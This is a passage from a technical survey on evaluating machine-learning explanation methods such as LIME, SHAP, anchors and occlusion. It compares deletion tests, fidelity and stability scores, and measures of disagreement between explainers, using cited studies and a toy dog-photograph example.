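| Head, body, grass | 0.05, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Body, head, grass | 0.05, 0.20, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.95, 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.40 |

LIME's ranking scores better on insertion, and occlusion's scores better on deletion. No ranking of the three parts gets the best possible score on both, because the head is the most useful part on its own but the body is the hardest to replace.

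Deletion tests are also uninformative for some models. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) removed the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. For one set of boosted trees, both methods scored about 0.62 whether the test removed 3 features or 82. The model's predictions changed by about the same amount each time, so the score could not show which ranking was better.

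Removing features also creates artificial inputs. One remedy is to retrain the model without the features and measure how much accuracy it loses. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people often use these explainers when they have no access to the model, which rules out retraining.

### Scores that a method meets by design

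A method can also score well on a measure because it is designed to satisfy it. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), KernelSHAP's values added up to the model's output in all 3,240 explanations, apart from rounding. The method forces this result, so it is not evidence that the individual values are reliable. LIME's median R² was 0.545 and hardly changed when the researchers replaced numeric values with coarser ones. A steady R² does not mean that the explanation stayed the same, because in one case the weight of a person's age changed by more than LIME's usual variation between runs.

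An explanation can score well on fidelity and still be wrong at the explained input. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME with formulas that must match the model's output at that input. LIME's advantage in fidelity was largest when its formula missed that output by about 1 or more, and it disappeared as the error approached zero.

Chagas, Viana and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy*, compared logic-based rules with LIME and anchors on a model trained on 120 patients. Their fidelity test keeps the features in an explanation and randomises the others. The logic-based rules scored 100%. This score was guaranteed because, unlike LIME and anchor explanations, the rules come with a solver's proof that they have no exceptions.

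Stability results also depend on how stability is defined. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, but in the study of coarser numeric values, LIME's weights changed less than SHAP's.

### When explainers disagree

If no test is decisive, a user might run several explainers and look for agreement. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Few compared the weights themselves, since LIME and SHAP define them differently.

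The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations:

- feature agreement: the share of top features that both lists contain
- rank agreement: the share that also have the same position
- sign agreement: the share that also have the same sign
- signed rank agreement: the share that match in both position and sign

The other two measures are the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. On the toy photograph, LIME and occlusion have a feature agreement of 1 for the top two parts but a rank agreement of 0. Their rank correlation is 0.5, and they put two of the three pairs in the same order.

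Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several inputs. Feature agreement looked better, but it could not fall below 0.6 because they compared the top five of only seven features, and any two such lists share at least three. When they compared each method's top 11 words on news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs.

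The result was very different on images, where LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Both methods used the same superpixels, so they had few parts to rank and hid the same regions. Their agreement does not show that either is right, because a badly chosen superpixel would affect both. Methods can also disagree without either being wrong, as LIME and occlusion did on the toy photograph.

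Users seem to have no good way to settle such conflicts. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to data scientists and researchers. In 86% of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explainers agree more. This may make the model easier to explain, but it cannot help someone who has to explain an existing closed model.

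### Rules, sets and weights on one scale

Krishna and colleagues left anchors out of their measurements, which need a weight for every feature. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat anchors as a boundary case in their survey. A comparison of rankings can include anchors only if their rules are first converted into weights.

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, give feature i the weight

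C_i = 1 − n_i/n

where n is the number of rows in the data set and n_i is the number that satisfy the rule's condition on that feature. If 20% of applicants have a FICO score of 649 or lower, that condition gets a weight of 0.80. A feature outside the rule gets 0.

This weight measures how rare a condition is, not how much it affects the model. If two conditions add equally to a rule's precision, but one holds for 5% of rows and the other for 50%, their weights are 0.95 and 0.50.

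Chatterjee and colleagues used the conversion to compare LIME, SHAP, anchors and a combination of all three on random forests. The table shows their average ranks in one set of runs, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Each average covers ten inputs, or five for the depression data.

| Data set | Complexity: LIME | Complexity: anchors | Stability: LIME | Stability: anchors | Faithfulness: LIME | Faithfulness: anchors |
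|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Taiwan credit | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| PAKDD2010 credit | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Breast cancer | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Student depression | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Anchors did best on complexity and worst on stability, but the complexity result owes much to the conversion. With R_i for the rank of feature i and d for the number of features, the complexity score is

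(Σ 1/R_i) · log(d + 1) · (1 + 0.5 · std(R))

Without ties, the ranks are always 1 to d, so every explanation of the same data gets the same score. An anchor can score differently because the conversion ties all the features it leaves out.

The faithfulness score is computed by changing one feature at a time and correlating the effect on the prediction with 1/R_i. This favours explanations that agree with occlusion. On the toy photograph, occlusion's ranking would score almost 1, while LIME's would score 0.05. The samples are also too small to rank the methods. LIME was ahead of anchors on the PAKDD2010 data in these runs but behind in another set, and differences in faithfulness were statistically significant only on the breast cancer data.

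*ProfileXAI* (2025) also compared LIME, SHAP and anchors, on two data sets with 13 and 16 features. Anchors needed three or four features, compared with about eight for SHAP. The paper judged LIME the best balance of robustness, brevity and fidelity. Average satisfaction was highest for SHAP, at 3.9 and 4.1. LIME scored about 0.2 lower, and anchors scored slightly below LIME.

No study described here tests all three methods together. The comparisons above leave out STREAK, and Elenberg and colleagues compared its image explanations only with versions of LIME. All three could be compared by reducing each explanation to a set of parts, which the toy photograph can illustrate.

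| Parts | Selected by | Probability with only these visible | Probability with only these hidden | Coverage as a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body | LIME's top two; STREAK in most orders | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |
| Head | Anchors | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Body, grass | STREAK in one order | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |

All three sets guarantee the label "dog", so they tie on precision. The head and body score highest on the model's probability, and the anchor scores highest on coverage. A comparison of sets would also leave out the sizes and signs of LIME's weights.
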